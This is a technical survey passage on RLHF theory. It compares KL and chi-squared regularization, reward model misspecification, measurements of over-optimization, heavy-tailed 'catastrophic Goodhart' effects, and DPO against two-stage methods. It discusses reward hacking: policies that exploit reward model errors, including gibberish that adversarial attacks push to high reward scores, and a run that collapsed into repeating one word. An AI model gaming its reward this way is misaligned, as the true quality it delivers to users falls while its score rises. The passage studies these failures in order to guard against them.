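An example with four responses illustrates the χ² method's advantage over KL regularization. The first response has reward 1/2 and reference probability 1/2. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One of them has reward 1 and the other 0, but the learner does not know which. The last response has reward 0 and the remaining probability. With constant probability, neither rare response appears in the data, so the fitted reward may assign the 1 to the wrong one. If it does and β is at most 1/(2·log n), the KL-regularized policy puts at least about half of its probability on the rare response with reward 0. It then loses at least roughly 1/4 relative to always giving the first response, while the χ² method can reduce the loss to the order of 1/√n.

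This example alone does not support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that no β makes the KL penalty competitive here. At β = 1/log n, the KL-regularized policy puts almost all its probability on the first response and loses only about 1/√n.

The conclusion does hold if the data contain a second kind of prompt. Let this prompt have two responses that are equally likely under π_ref and whose rewards differ by 1/(2·log n). Any β above 1/(2·log n) makes the policy give the worse response at least 27% of the time, at a cost of at least 0.13/log n. Any smaller β fails on the first kind of prompt. With both kinds in the mix, the loss falls no faster than 1/log n, which is exponentially slower in terms of the data required. (Huang and colleagues also refer to a more elaborate construction that covers every β.)

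### When the KL penalty is enough

Wu and colleagues' result for plain maximum likelihood supports the opposing view, that the KL penalty already provides the protection pessimism would. The two sides disagree partly because they have different objectives. Huang and colleagues want high true reward and tune β, which has to shrink as data accumulate. Wu and colleagues include the KL penalty in the objective and hold β fixed, so their factor of exp(2/β) stays constant as n grows. Their simulations used linear features, six responses and β = 1, where the exponential factor is harmless. Plain maximum likelihood did about as well as optimistic methods in these simulations, with slightly higher cumulative regret.

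The exponential bound can also be very loose when β is small. Let q be the share of π_ref's responses whose reward is within β of the highest for the prompt. The average of exp(r/β) under π_ref is then at least q·exp(max r/β − 1), so the density ratio is at most e/q. If a tenth of the responses are within β of the highest reward, no response becomes more than about 27 times as likely, however small β is.

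This leads to a floor without exp(R/β). Let q* be this share for the true reward and q̂ the share for the fitted reward, each taken at its smallest over prompts. The gap is at most the difference between the mean errors under π̂ and π*. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to each gives

gap ≤ (√(e/q*) + √(e/q̂))·ε₂/(2√γ).

With R = 1, ε₂ = 0.01 and both shares at 10%, this is about 0.12. At β = 0.1, the bound using exp(R/β) was 14.

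Even if π_ref often produces good responses, which makes q* large, q̂ is tiny when the reward model greatly overrates a rare response, and the policy can still move to that response. A developer can estimate q̂ by scoring samples from π_ref, but ten thousand samples will usually miss a response that occurs once in a million samples.

There is some evidence about q*. Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out that picking the best of several samples from π_ref competes with well-tuned reinforcement learning on open-ended conversation, and that reference models can solve most of a set of maths problems if allowed several attempts. Neither observation shows how the reward model scores responses that π_ref almost never produces.

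Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, shows that plain estimation can fail at small β even when the data cover the optimal policy well. In Liu's example, π_ref puts half its probability on a main action that succeeds with probability 3/4, and spreads the other half over thousands of rare actions that each succeed with probability 1/2. The data contain about one trial of each rare action, so the many that succeed on that trial appear perfect. A policy learned with a weak penalty gives them at least half its probability, and its expected loss is at least 9% of the difference in value between success and failure.

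A pessimistic estimator learns on the same problem. The learner here observes outcomes instead of comparisons, and its model is correctly specified, so the failure comes entirely from noise. The theorem requires β to be at most 1/35 of the difference in value between success and failure, so exp(R/β) exceeds 10¹⁵.

It is not known whether a large β makes pessimism unnecessary in Liu's setting. In a simulation on another family of problems, plain estimation lost less than either of two pessimistic variants when β was eight times the largest possible total reward.

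Long interactions weaken the density-ratio argument in another way. If a language model writes a single response, its own tokens determine each next state, and the bound exp(R/β) holds for the response as a whole. In a conversation, the user's replies add randomness. Liu shows that the density ratio over a whole interaction can then be unbounded, even with bounded rewards. A weaker guarantee survives. Let H be the average length of an interaction, with a reward of at most 1 per step. Any event with probability P under the optimal policy has probability at least

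exp(−2.75·H/β)·P^(1 + 6H/β)

under π_ref. At β = 6H, an event that happens 1% of the time under the optimal policy is guaranteed a probability of only 0.006% under π_ref. For a single response with R = H, the guarantee at the same β would be 0.85%. For some chains of decisions with β at least H, a loss of this power-law form does occur, although with a smaller exponent.

### Measurements of over-optimization

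Over-optimization means that further training raises the fitted reward but lowers the true one. The classic measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), which used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators to measure both rewards. The gold reward first rose like the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then fell. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between fitted and true reward grows predictably with optimization strength, and later work found similar declines for methods that train no separate reward model.

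The covariance rule predicts the first part of this curve. When the fitted reward correlates positively with the true reward, the true reward rises in proportion to √KL, with a slope set by the correlation. The true reward starts to fall when the covariance under the current policy, rather than under π_ref, turns negative. A reward model can therefore be useful on typical responses but harmful on those that training makes common.

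In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how the height of the peak depends on the number of comparisons. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then drew 8,192 responses from a fixed reference model for each of 128 new prompts. From these, they either picked the response with the highest fitted reward among N, or approximated the Gibbs policy by reweighting the whole pool by the exponential of the fitted reward.

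Aouad and colleagues report that the highest gold reward grew roughly like √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99% of the variation under both methods, while linear growth explained at most 57%. The √log M fit was hardly distinguishable from a log M fit for that model, but it was significantly better for the two larger ones. When they instead drew the labels from a Bradley–Terry model, about a third of the labels changed, and the fit was slightly looser.

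They also prove an upper bound of this form. If the true rewards are independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation s, no policy can gain more than

s·√(2·min(KL, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with KL matches the covariance rule for a perfect correlation. The part with M says that a larger KL budget is of no use unless the data can identify better responses, so Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget that grows like log(pM).

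The peaks kept rising as the dataset grew to its largest size, so the experiment shows no sign of a misspecification floor in that range. But the reward models were neural networks with all parameters trainable, which makes them much more flexible than a linear reward with fixed features. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold reward to find each peak. A developer without access to the true reward would have to choose β another way and could optimize past the peak.

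These measurements can miss rare failures because they only cover responses in the sampled pool. A response that π_ref produces once in a million samples has less than a 1% chance of appearing among 8,192 samples. If it doesn't appear, the reweighted policy can't produce it, whereas reinforcement learning can still raise its probability.

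## What changes when reward errors can be extreme?

Reward models often have no limit on their scores, and if their range R is very large, the factor exp(R/β) from the previous section makes the bound too loose to be useful. The effect of reward errors then depends on how quickly high rewards become rare under π_ref. A reward is light-tailed if E_ref[exp(s·r)] is finite for some s > 0, and heavy-tailed if it is infinite for every s > 0. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while Student's t and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed because the probability of a reward above x falls more slowly than any exponential in x.

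Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this distinction determines whether a small KL divergence limits the fitted reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Large rewards at almost no KL cost

Suppose the fitted reward is heavy-tailed under π_ref and has a finite mean. Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues says that for any M and any ε > 0, some distribution has a mean reward above M and a KL divergence from π_ref below ε. (This ε is only a small number, not the misspecification.)

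The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, multiplying the probability of every such response by the same factor. These rewards all exceed t, so the mean rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t)·log((c/t)/P_ref(r > t)).

For a heavy-tailed reward, −log P_ref(r > t) grows more slowly than t, so this cost goes to zero as t grows.

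The table shows this calculation for c = 10 and a reward that follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The last column gives the χ² divergence D from the previous section.

| Threshold t | P(r > t) under π_ref | P(r > t) after the change | Gain in mean reward | KL | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 15 | 1.05 | 4,500 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 | 45,000 |
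| 10,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 15 | 0.020 | 450,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.0003 | 45 million |

The gain is 15 rather than 10 because rewards above t average about 1.5t for this distribution. A normally distributed reward with the same variance would need a KL divergence of at least 37.5 for the same gain. If the new probability is t^(−0.8) instead of 10/t, then as t increases from 10,000 to a million, the gain grows from 9.5 to 24 while the KL divergence falls from 0.012 to 0.0005.

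The true reward hardly changes, because the new policy moves only c/t of π_ref's probability mass. If the true reward has range R, its mean changes by at most R·c/t, which is one hundred-thousandth of R in the last row. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the fitted reward is arbitrarily high but the true reward is no better than before training.

Their Theorem 3 extends the result to language models, which generate one token at a time. The construction changes each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so the KL divergence between the policies over whole responses equals the KL divergence between their reward distributions. A language model can then reproduce the new distribution over responses token by token.

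### When does an optimal policy exist?

Theorem 1 shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. With a fixed β, the question is which policy maximizes the penalized fitted reward, and whether there is one at all. For a single prompt, the highest attainable value is

β·log E_ref[exp(r̂/β)],

a formula that *Average optimality for risk-sensitive control with general state space* (2007) states for functions bounded on at least one side. If the expectation is infinite, so is the highest value. To see this, cap the reward at k and take the Gibbs policy of the capped reward. Its penalized value is at least β·log E_ref[exp(min(r̂, k)/β)], which grows without limit as k rises. Every policy can then be improved on, and the Gibbs formula has no normalizing constant. For a heavy-tailed reward this happens at every β.

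Zou, Perlaza and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms via the Worst-Case Data-Generating Probability Measure*, give the matching condition for maximizing an expectation under a KL limit, and note that bounded functions always satisfy it. *Large deviations for singularly interacting diffusions* (2020) gives an example of a borderline case. If the density of the reward falls like e^(−r/β)/r^1.5, the normalizing constant is finite, but the Gibbs policy has infinite mean reward and infinite KL. The supremum of the objective is then finite, but no policy attains it.

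The earlier theorems assume bounded features and bounded weights, which rule all of this out for linear rewards. It can still happen with an unbounded feature such as word count. Suppose the reward is 0.01 per word, and the lengths of π_ref's responses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 200 words. The Gibbs policy then has a mean length of 400 words at β = 4, 1,000 at β = 2.5 and 4,200 at β = 2.1. At β = 2 and below, there is no optimal policy, because a policy with longer responses can always achieve a higher regularized objective. If the lengths were lognormal, there would be no optimal policy at any β. Using the logarithm of the word count as the feature removes the problem in both cases.

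A reward weight of 0.01 per word may predict comparisons between responses of ordinary length quite well, so the average misspecification can be small. But if the true reward is bounded and word count is not, any nonzero weight on word count makes the uniform error infinite. Predicted reward differences can then be arbitrarily large, so the curvature constant γ is zero and the floors that divide by γ become infinite.

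Real language models have a maximum length, so their rewards are bounded in a strict sense. Kwa and colleagues call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. A very high bound helps little, even though it guarantees that an optimal policy exists for every β, as it does when the Student's t reward is clipped at 10,000. Even at β = 300, that policy produces responses with rewards at or near the cap more than 99% of the time, while π_ref does so about once in a trillion samples. The optimal policy's KL divergence is about 27, far above that of the low-KL policies in the table. This agrees with a caveat from Kwa and colleagues, who think that with a fixed β the KL is more likely to grow along with the reward than to vanish. They are more worried about training that holds the KL at a target value, as some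 RLHF systems do by adjusting β.

### Light-tailed errors

If the reward is light-tailed, a bounded KL divergence allows only a bounded gain, and the gain goes to zero as the KL does (Kwa and colleagues, Theorem 2). For a normal reward with standard deviation s, the gain is at most s·√(2·KL), as in the previous section.

Theorem 4 concerns the true reward. Let the fitted reward be r* + e, where the error e is independent of r* under π_ref, both are light-tailed, and r* has no upper limit. The theorem says that the true reward of the optimal policy grows without bound as β falls to zero. The printed proof assumes its conclusion in the last step, but independence gives a short proof. The Gibbs policy weights responses by

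exp(r*/β)·exp(e/β),

and the second factor is independent of the first. The true reward therefore has exactly the distribution that it would have if the reward model were perfect. The error costs only KL. If e is normal with standard deviation s, the suboptimality gap is s²/(2β), the same form as the bound for errors of at most ε.

The theorem also needs a stronger condition than light tails as defined above. The limit β → 0 makes sense only if exp(r̂/β) has a finite mean for every β. An exponentially distributed r̂ is light-tailed but fails this condition, so no optimal policy exists once β is small enough.

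Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, found the same middle case for best-of-N selection, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score. They assume the true reward is bounded and the error is independent of it. As N grows, the true reward of the selected response approaches its maximum if the errors are normal, and returns to its average under π_ref if they have a power-law tail. With Laplace errors of scale b, whose tails are exponential, it levels off in between. Their formula for this limit equals the true reward of the Gibbs policy of r* at β = b, which is also the value of β below which the fitted reward has no optimal policy.

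### Errors that depend on the true reward

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems not to hold in practice. They note that Gao and colleagues observed over-optimization, which light-tailed, independent errors would rule out. They favor dependence as the explanation.

Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the error is unbiased at every level of true reward. The true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Selecting for a very high fitted reward then mostly selects responses whose true reward is in that range. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting true reward as 0. It should be 1, because selection still favors higher true reward within the range, but with either value the true reward does not grow without bound.

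*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proved that when the true reward and the error are jointly normal, the true reward keeps rising under selection if its variance exceeds that of the error, whatever their correlation. Joint normality also makes the covariance rule of the previous section exact for the Gibbs policy, so the true reward changes by Cov_ref(r̂, r*)/β at every β. The variance condition ensures that this covariance is positive. Majka and El-Mhamdi also constructed a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the true reward is small. With this error, selection drives the true reward to its minimum, not just back to its average.

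Light tails alone do not prevent a similar failure. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers answers that are either correct or wrong, with normally distributed scores in each group. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, best-of-N first improves and then deteriorates as N grows. For a mean difference of 1 and standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, the paper's formula implies that the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at about 260 samples.

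The same model gives a simple result for the KL penalty. The Gibbs policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

exp(1/β − 0.345/β²).

If π_ref answers correctly half the time, the share of correct answers rises to 67% at β = 0.69, falls back to 50% at β = 0.345, and is below 3% at β = 0.2. Every reward in this example is light-tailed, and the optimal policy exists at every β.

### Tails of actual reward models

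Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the reward distributions for two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 2 7B-chat.

They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and computed the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values in the sample to estimate how slowly a power-law tail decays. For a true power law, the estimate should settle as the number of values used varies. The Pythia scores looked close to normal. Starling's scores on Llama's text did too, and their Hill estimate never settled. Starling's scores on random tokens were less clear, with one outlier and a heavier tail than a normal distribution has.

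These tests would detect a tail like that of the Student's t distribution above, where the largest of 16,000 draws is typically around 26, or 15 standard deviations. But they can miss extreme scores on very rare responses, as can the measurements of over-optimization.

Kwa and colleagues therefore also ran an adversarial search for high-scoring sequences. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text, but its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that produces it 1% of the time has a KL divergence of

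0.01·(log 0.01 + 1,339.7) ≈ 13.35,

which matches the paper. The gain in reward is 0.01·(2.2377 − 0.3329) ≈ 0.019. (The paper prints 0.026, which its own inputs do not give, but the conclusion stands.) For the same KL, a policy could always return a response from the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's outputs. The Gibbs policy would produce this sequence with appreciable probability only if β were below about 0.0014.

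Later reward models can give much higher scores to worthless text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) attacked a model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. Answers from GPT-5 scored 17.5 on average, random tokens scored −3.4, and gibberish from the two versions of the attack averaged 33.6 and 43.8. The attack used no KL penalty, so it shows that extreme errors exist, but not that regularized training would reach them. Whether it would depends on how improbable the gibberish is under an ordinary language model, which the scores don't measure.

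*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent open reward models still look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses "heavy" in a different sense. It rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, estimates a tail for each prompt, and calls the tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum. The density ratio of the Gibbs policy is then small, so these heavy tails are not the kind that make a KL penalty fail.

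The shape of the score distribution may also be the wrong thing to measure. Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks whose answers can be checked, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than average. All six were on the same coding benchmark. In one of them, choosing the program that a Starling 7B model scored highest out of 32 lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points compared with choosing at random.

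They then checked which statistics predict where a smaller N would help on held-out data. Correctness among the top-ranked responses predicted this almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. The figure was 0.97 for ordinary ranking accuracy and only 0.36 for the spread of the highest scores, which ignores correctness. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, so this does not test KL-regularized training, where the size of the scores also matters.

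### Training on heavy-tailed rewards

Kwa and colleagues constructed a heavy-tailed reward because the reward models they tested looked light-tailed. They trained Pythia 1B on a reward model's score plus an error term based on how often the word "the" appears, and adjusted β to keep the KL near a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later, the completions consisted largely of that word, and the fitted reward exceeded a billion. They note that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

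Zhang, Li and colleagues instead raised the reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping their signs, which preserves the ranking of responses but stretches the tail. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with β = 1 and judged it with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, the score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from π_ref. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the tail. The 8th power turns a score of 3 into 6,561, so with β fixed it also makes the penalty much weaker relative to the reward.

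The collapse disappeared when they replaced KL with a Rényi divergence of order 2 or higher, which penalizes large density ratios more heavily. The divergence of order 2 is log(1 + 2D), where D is the χ² divergence in the table's last column. In that table, D grows in proportion to t while the KL falls towards zero. The χ² inequality of the previous section limits gains in reward as well as errors, so for the Student's t reward, any policy that gains 15 must have a D of at least 37.5. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove a bound for Rényi divergences of any order above 1, for rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−x^a) for some a > 0.

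The LessWrong post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, on the work of Kwa and colleagues, suggests a stricter remedy, capping the density ratio itself. Bounding the reward is simpler, but it can introduce a new error when the true reward is heavy-tailed. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a developer clips the profits and losses of a stock-trading agent, which leaves the agent no reason to account for the largest ones.

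## Does training without a reward model avoid the error?

The bounds so far apply to a two-stage method that fits a reward and then optimizes a policy against it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the first stage and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The reward can still be misspecified, because every policy class has a corresponding class of rewards, and DPO fits a reward from that class.

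### The reward inside the policy

Recall that r* equals β·log(π*/π_ref) up to a shift per prompt. DPO puts this expression into the logistic log-likelihood and chooses the policy that maximizes the sum of

log σ(β·log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

The quantity β·log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward of π. DPO therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood, and its reward class is the set of implicit rewards of policies in the policy class.

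Nika and colleagues analyse DPO for log-linear policies, which are proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x,y)) for some policy features ψ. If π_ref belongs to this class, with weights θ₀, the implicit reward is

β·(θ − θ₀)·ψ(x,y)

plus a shift per prompt. This is a linear reward with weights ω = β·(θ − θ₀), and DPO is logistic regression on differences in ψ. The score equation, the limiting parameter and the misspecification floors all carry over with ψ in place of φ. If the two sets of features are the same and no limit on the weights binds, DPO and the two-stage method return the same policy from the same data.

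For a correct model, Nika and colleagues derive a rate of √(d/n) for the two-stage method and d/(βn) for DPO. With shared features the two methods compute the same thing, so the difference in rates comes from the proofs, and later work obtained 1/(βn) rates for the two-stage method too. DPO can have a real advantage when its policy features express more of the true reward than the reward model's features do.

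### Does a smaller β remove the error?

Nika and colleagues claim a larger advantage. Their Theorem 6.2 says that under misspecification, with high probability,

G(π̂) ≤ D(π̂) + O(Λ_P·d_P/(βn)) + min{2ε_app, C·β·KL(π_lin ‖ π*)}.

G, D and ε_app are defined as in Theorem 6.1 of Nika and colleagues, which has only 2ε_app as its last term. Λ_P and d_P are the coverage factor and dimension of the policy features, and π_lin is the best log-linear approximation to π*. The proof gives C = Y·exp(2B), where Y is the number of responses and B is the largest allowed length of θ. They conclude that DPO's extra term vanishes as n grows if β is of order 1/√n and the KL divergence stays bounded.

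The same section of their paper assumes that π* is log-linear. Under that assumption, r* is linear in ψ, so DPO has no misspecification for tuning to remove. The proof doesn't use the assumption, however, so the theorem is worth testing when π* lies outside the log-linear class.

By the identity from the first section, β·KL(π_lin ‖ π*) is exactly the suboptimality gap of π_lin. The optimal policy also changes with β, moving toward the best responses as β falls. Taking π_lin to be the log-linear policy with the highest objective, the term tends to

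E[max over y of r*(x,y)] − (the highest expected true reward of any log-linear policy).

This limit is zero if some weight vector scores the best response y* above all others for every prompt. Scaling up those weights gives a policy that almost always answers with y*, and its gap is at most about β·E[log(1/π_ref(y*|x))].

Bounded weights rule this out. With features of length at most 1, every policy in the class gives every response a probability of at least exp(−2B)/Y, so its loss of reward does not vanish as β shrinks. The KL divergence then grows like 1/β, and β·KL approaches a positive constant. For fixed B, multiplying by C raises this limit to at least the sum of all responses' shortfalls from the best one, averaged over prompts. That sum is at least as large as the most reward any policy could lose.

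DPO can fail even when β·KL goes to zero. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Three responses have true rewards (1, 1, 0) and feature values (1, −1, 0), π_ref is uniform, and annotators see all three pairs equally often. A linear reward can't rank both good responses above the third. By symmetry, DPO's weight is zero, so its policy stays at π_ref. The table shows suboptimality gaps with unlimited comparisons.

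| β | Best log-linear policy, any θ | Best log-linear policy, θ between −2 and 2 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

Without a bound on θ, the KL divergence between the best log-linear policy and π* converges to log 2, so the condition of Nika and colleagues holds. The best log-linear policy puts its probability on one of the two good responses. DPO never reaches this policy because it fits an implicit reward whose limiting weights ω do not depend on β when no bound is active. Lowering β only makes the policy follow the same fitted reward more closely.

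The theorem is also false as stated, even with the constant from its proof. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have true rewards (0, 0.1, 0) and features (0, 0.1, 1), and annotators compare only A with B. With a uniform π_ref, β = B = 1 and unlimited comparisons, DPO's gap is 0.12. The best log-linear policy has a gap of 0.0009 and the theorem's C is about 22, so the theorem's bound on DPO's gap is only 0.02.

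Like the proof of Theorem 6.1, this proof incorrectly treats the comparisons as if π_lin had generated them. It also factors the largest ratio between two policies out of a sum with both positive and negative terms, which is not valid in general.

### When the policy cannot follow the reward

Gopalan and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite about DPO. In their version of the three-response example with true rewards (1, 2, 0), the policy has one parameter and π_ref is uniform. When 50 of every 60 comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO's weight is 0.40 at β = 1. The probability of response 2, the best one, falls from 33% to 21%, and the average true reward drops from 1 to 0.895. With equal numbers of each pair, the average true reward rises to 1.17, as it did for the two-stage method earlier.

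A two-stage method whose reward model used the same feature would match DPO in both cases. Gopalan and colleagues instead compare DPO with a two-stage method that optimizes the exact r* and is restricted only in its policy class. This method can't lower the true reward below π_ref's, because it could always stay at π_ref and incur no KL penalty.

They analyse this two-stage method for large β, where the policy moves only slightly. Expected reward is then approximately linear in θ − θ₀ and the KL penalty approximately quadratic, so the best policy has

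θ − θ₀ = (1/β)·F⁻¹·E_ref[r*·∇log π_ref].

The gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters, and the Fisher information matrix F is the average outer product of these gradients under π_ref. If F is singular, a pseudo-inverse replaces F⁻¹. For log-linear policies, the formula implies that the weights β·(θ − θ₀) are the coefficients of a least-squares regression of r* on ψ under π_ref, with a separate intercept for each prompt.

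The residual of this regression is uncorrelated with the features, so to this order of approximation it doesn't affect the two-stage policy. But it does affect which response annotators choose. DPO fits those choices using only the policy's features, which shifts its weights away from the regression coefficients by an amount that depends on which pairs annotators see.

### Giving the residual its own variables

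AuxDPO, the remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, adds a free variable δ(x,y) to the implicit reward of each response. It fits δ together with θ, under the constraint E_ref[δ·∇log π_ref] = 0. In the three-response example, the constraint makes δ equal for responses 1 and 2, and the true reward splits exactly:

(1, 2, 0) = −0.5·(1, −1, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0).

The enlarged model therefore fits all three pairs. As long as the data include enough different pairs to determine θ, θ = −0.5 regardless of how often each pair appears. The average true reward is 1.20 for both sets of counts, which is higher than DPO's in either case.

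The approximation behind AuxDPO is less accurate at moderate β. At β = 1, the best log-linear policy in this example has θ ≈ −1.0 and a true reward of 1.42, so AuxDPO moves only half as far as it should. In the example with rewards (1, 1, 0), the reward is uncorrelated with the feature under π_ref, so AuxDPO, like DPO, stays at π_ref. At β = 0.1, AuxDPO's gap is 0.29, compared with 0.07 for a two-stage method with the exact reward and the same policy class.

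For log-linear policies, the regression also shows what error remains. Leaving out δ, AuxDPO's implicit reward has a root-mean-square error of exactly ε₂ under π_ref, where ε₂ is now the average misspecification in the policy's features. If both this reward and r* have range at most R, the density-ratio argument for the KL penalty gives a misspecification floor of

exp(R/β)·ε₂²/(2β).

This is lower than the corresponding floor for maximum likelihood by a factor of 4γ, and the comparisons no longer have to come from π_ref. The exponential dependence on 1/β remains.

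The method is harder to apply to large language models than to the small examples. The practical version has two auxiliary variables per comparison and requires a weighted sum of the responses' gradients to be zero. A model with billions of parameters usually has far more parameters than the dataset has responses. If the gradients are linearly independent, as one would expect, the only exact solution is δ = 0, which is ordinary DPO. Gopalan and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty on each batch and add a small bonus for larger δ to avoid this solution. An improvement over DPO could come from the auxiliary variables or the bonus, so it would not necessarily confirm the geometric argument.

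They report large improvements on two benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and MMLU-Pro. RewardBench 2 has preferred and rejected answers, and they turned MMLU-Pro's ten-option exam questions into pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B either on 80% of the benchmark being tested or on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The main measure was the percentage change from the untrained model in how often the preferred answer had the higher likelihood.

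Training the 8B model on UltraFeedback raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 32% with AuxDPO and 14% with DPO. The smallest model's accuracy rose by 18% with AuxDPO and fell by 8% with DPO. When the 8B model wrote its own answers to MMLU-Pro, 25.4% were correct before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO.

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, beat AuxDPO in one of them. The experiments did not include a two-stage method, so they don't show whether AuxDPO recovers the policy it is meant to approximate. They also measured accuracy rather than the regularized objective.

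### Which class contains the truth?

Shi and colleagues compare the methods more systematically. They assume that annotators follow a Bradley–Terry model, that both responses in each comparison come from π_ref, and that each method has unlimited data and solves its optimization problem exactly. They measure performance by J under the true reward.

| Is r* in the reward class? | Is π* in the policy class? | Result |
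|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods are optimal |
| Yes | No | The two-stage method attains the best value in the policy class; DPO does no better, and strictly worse on some problems |
| No | Yes | DPO is optimal; the two-stage method does no better, and strictly worse on some problems |
| No | No; reward class equals the implicit rewards | Both attain the same value |
| No | No; reward class is strictly smaller than the implicit rewards | Either can win |
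| No | No; reward class is strictly larger than the implicit rewards | Either can win |

The example with rewards (1, 1, 0) proves both strict inequalities. At β = 0.1, a two-stage method with the exact reward and log-linear policies reaches J = 0.89, while DPO stays at 0.67. If instead the reward model is linear and the policy is unrestricted, the two-stage method stays at 0.67 and DPO reaches 0.96.

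The other two papers disagree mostly about which row applies. Gopalan and colleagues give the two-stage method an exact reward and restrict the policy, which is the second row. Nika and colleagues assume a misspecified reward model and a policy class that contains the optimal policy, which is the third. DPO is then optimal at any β, so they don't need to tune β. Their wider claim, for an optimal policy outside the class, also assumes that DPO finds the best policy in the class, an assumption the examples above contradict. With log-linear policies and a linear reward in the same features, the fourth row applies and the choice of method makes no difference.

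The last two rows show only that examples exist in both directions, and some of the examples are slight. In one, a larger reward class makes the two-stage method worse than DPO, but a short calculation gives a difference in J of only about 0.000005. In another, the reward class contains a single incorrect reward that happens to lead to a better policy than DPO's.

Online DPO, which collects fresh comparisons from the current policy, doesn't reliably avoid the error either. When the reward class is correct and the policy class is not, it can't beat the two-stage method, and Shi and colleagues give a numerical example in which it does no better than ordinary DPO. When both classes are wrong and equally expressive, they give an example in which online DPO beats both the two-stage method and ordinary DPO. This advantage isn't general, since fresh pairs barely reduced the gap in the earlier simulation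 when the first fit had the wrong sign.

Shi and colleagues also ran small experiments with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, using a separate reward model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the learned reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The two-stage method did better than DPO when it used the exact reward and the policy was weak. DPO did better when the reward model was weak, whether the policy was weak or strong. These runs used online DPO, so they test the table's results for ordinary DPO only indirectly.

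It is hard to say which row describes a real system. Reward models are often much smaller than policies, with 6 billion parameters against 175 billion in one well-known case, which suggests the reward model is the weaker of the two. But the policy has a harder function to represent. A language model chooses one token at a time, so its implicit reward must reflect how each partial response is likely to continue under π_ref. A reward that is simple in the features of a whole response can therefore require a complicated policy.

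This extra complexity can increase the amount of data needed even when both classes are correct. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the unknown part of the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, reward learning that exploits this sparsity has a mean squared error of at most order √(k·log d/n), while DPO's is at least of order d/n. Ignoring constants, these bounds show that reward learning has the smaller error only when n is below d²/(k·log d), or about 200,000 for d = 4,096 and k = 10. With more data, the upper bound for reward learning is above the lower bound for DPO, so the bounds don't show which method has the smaller error.

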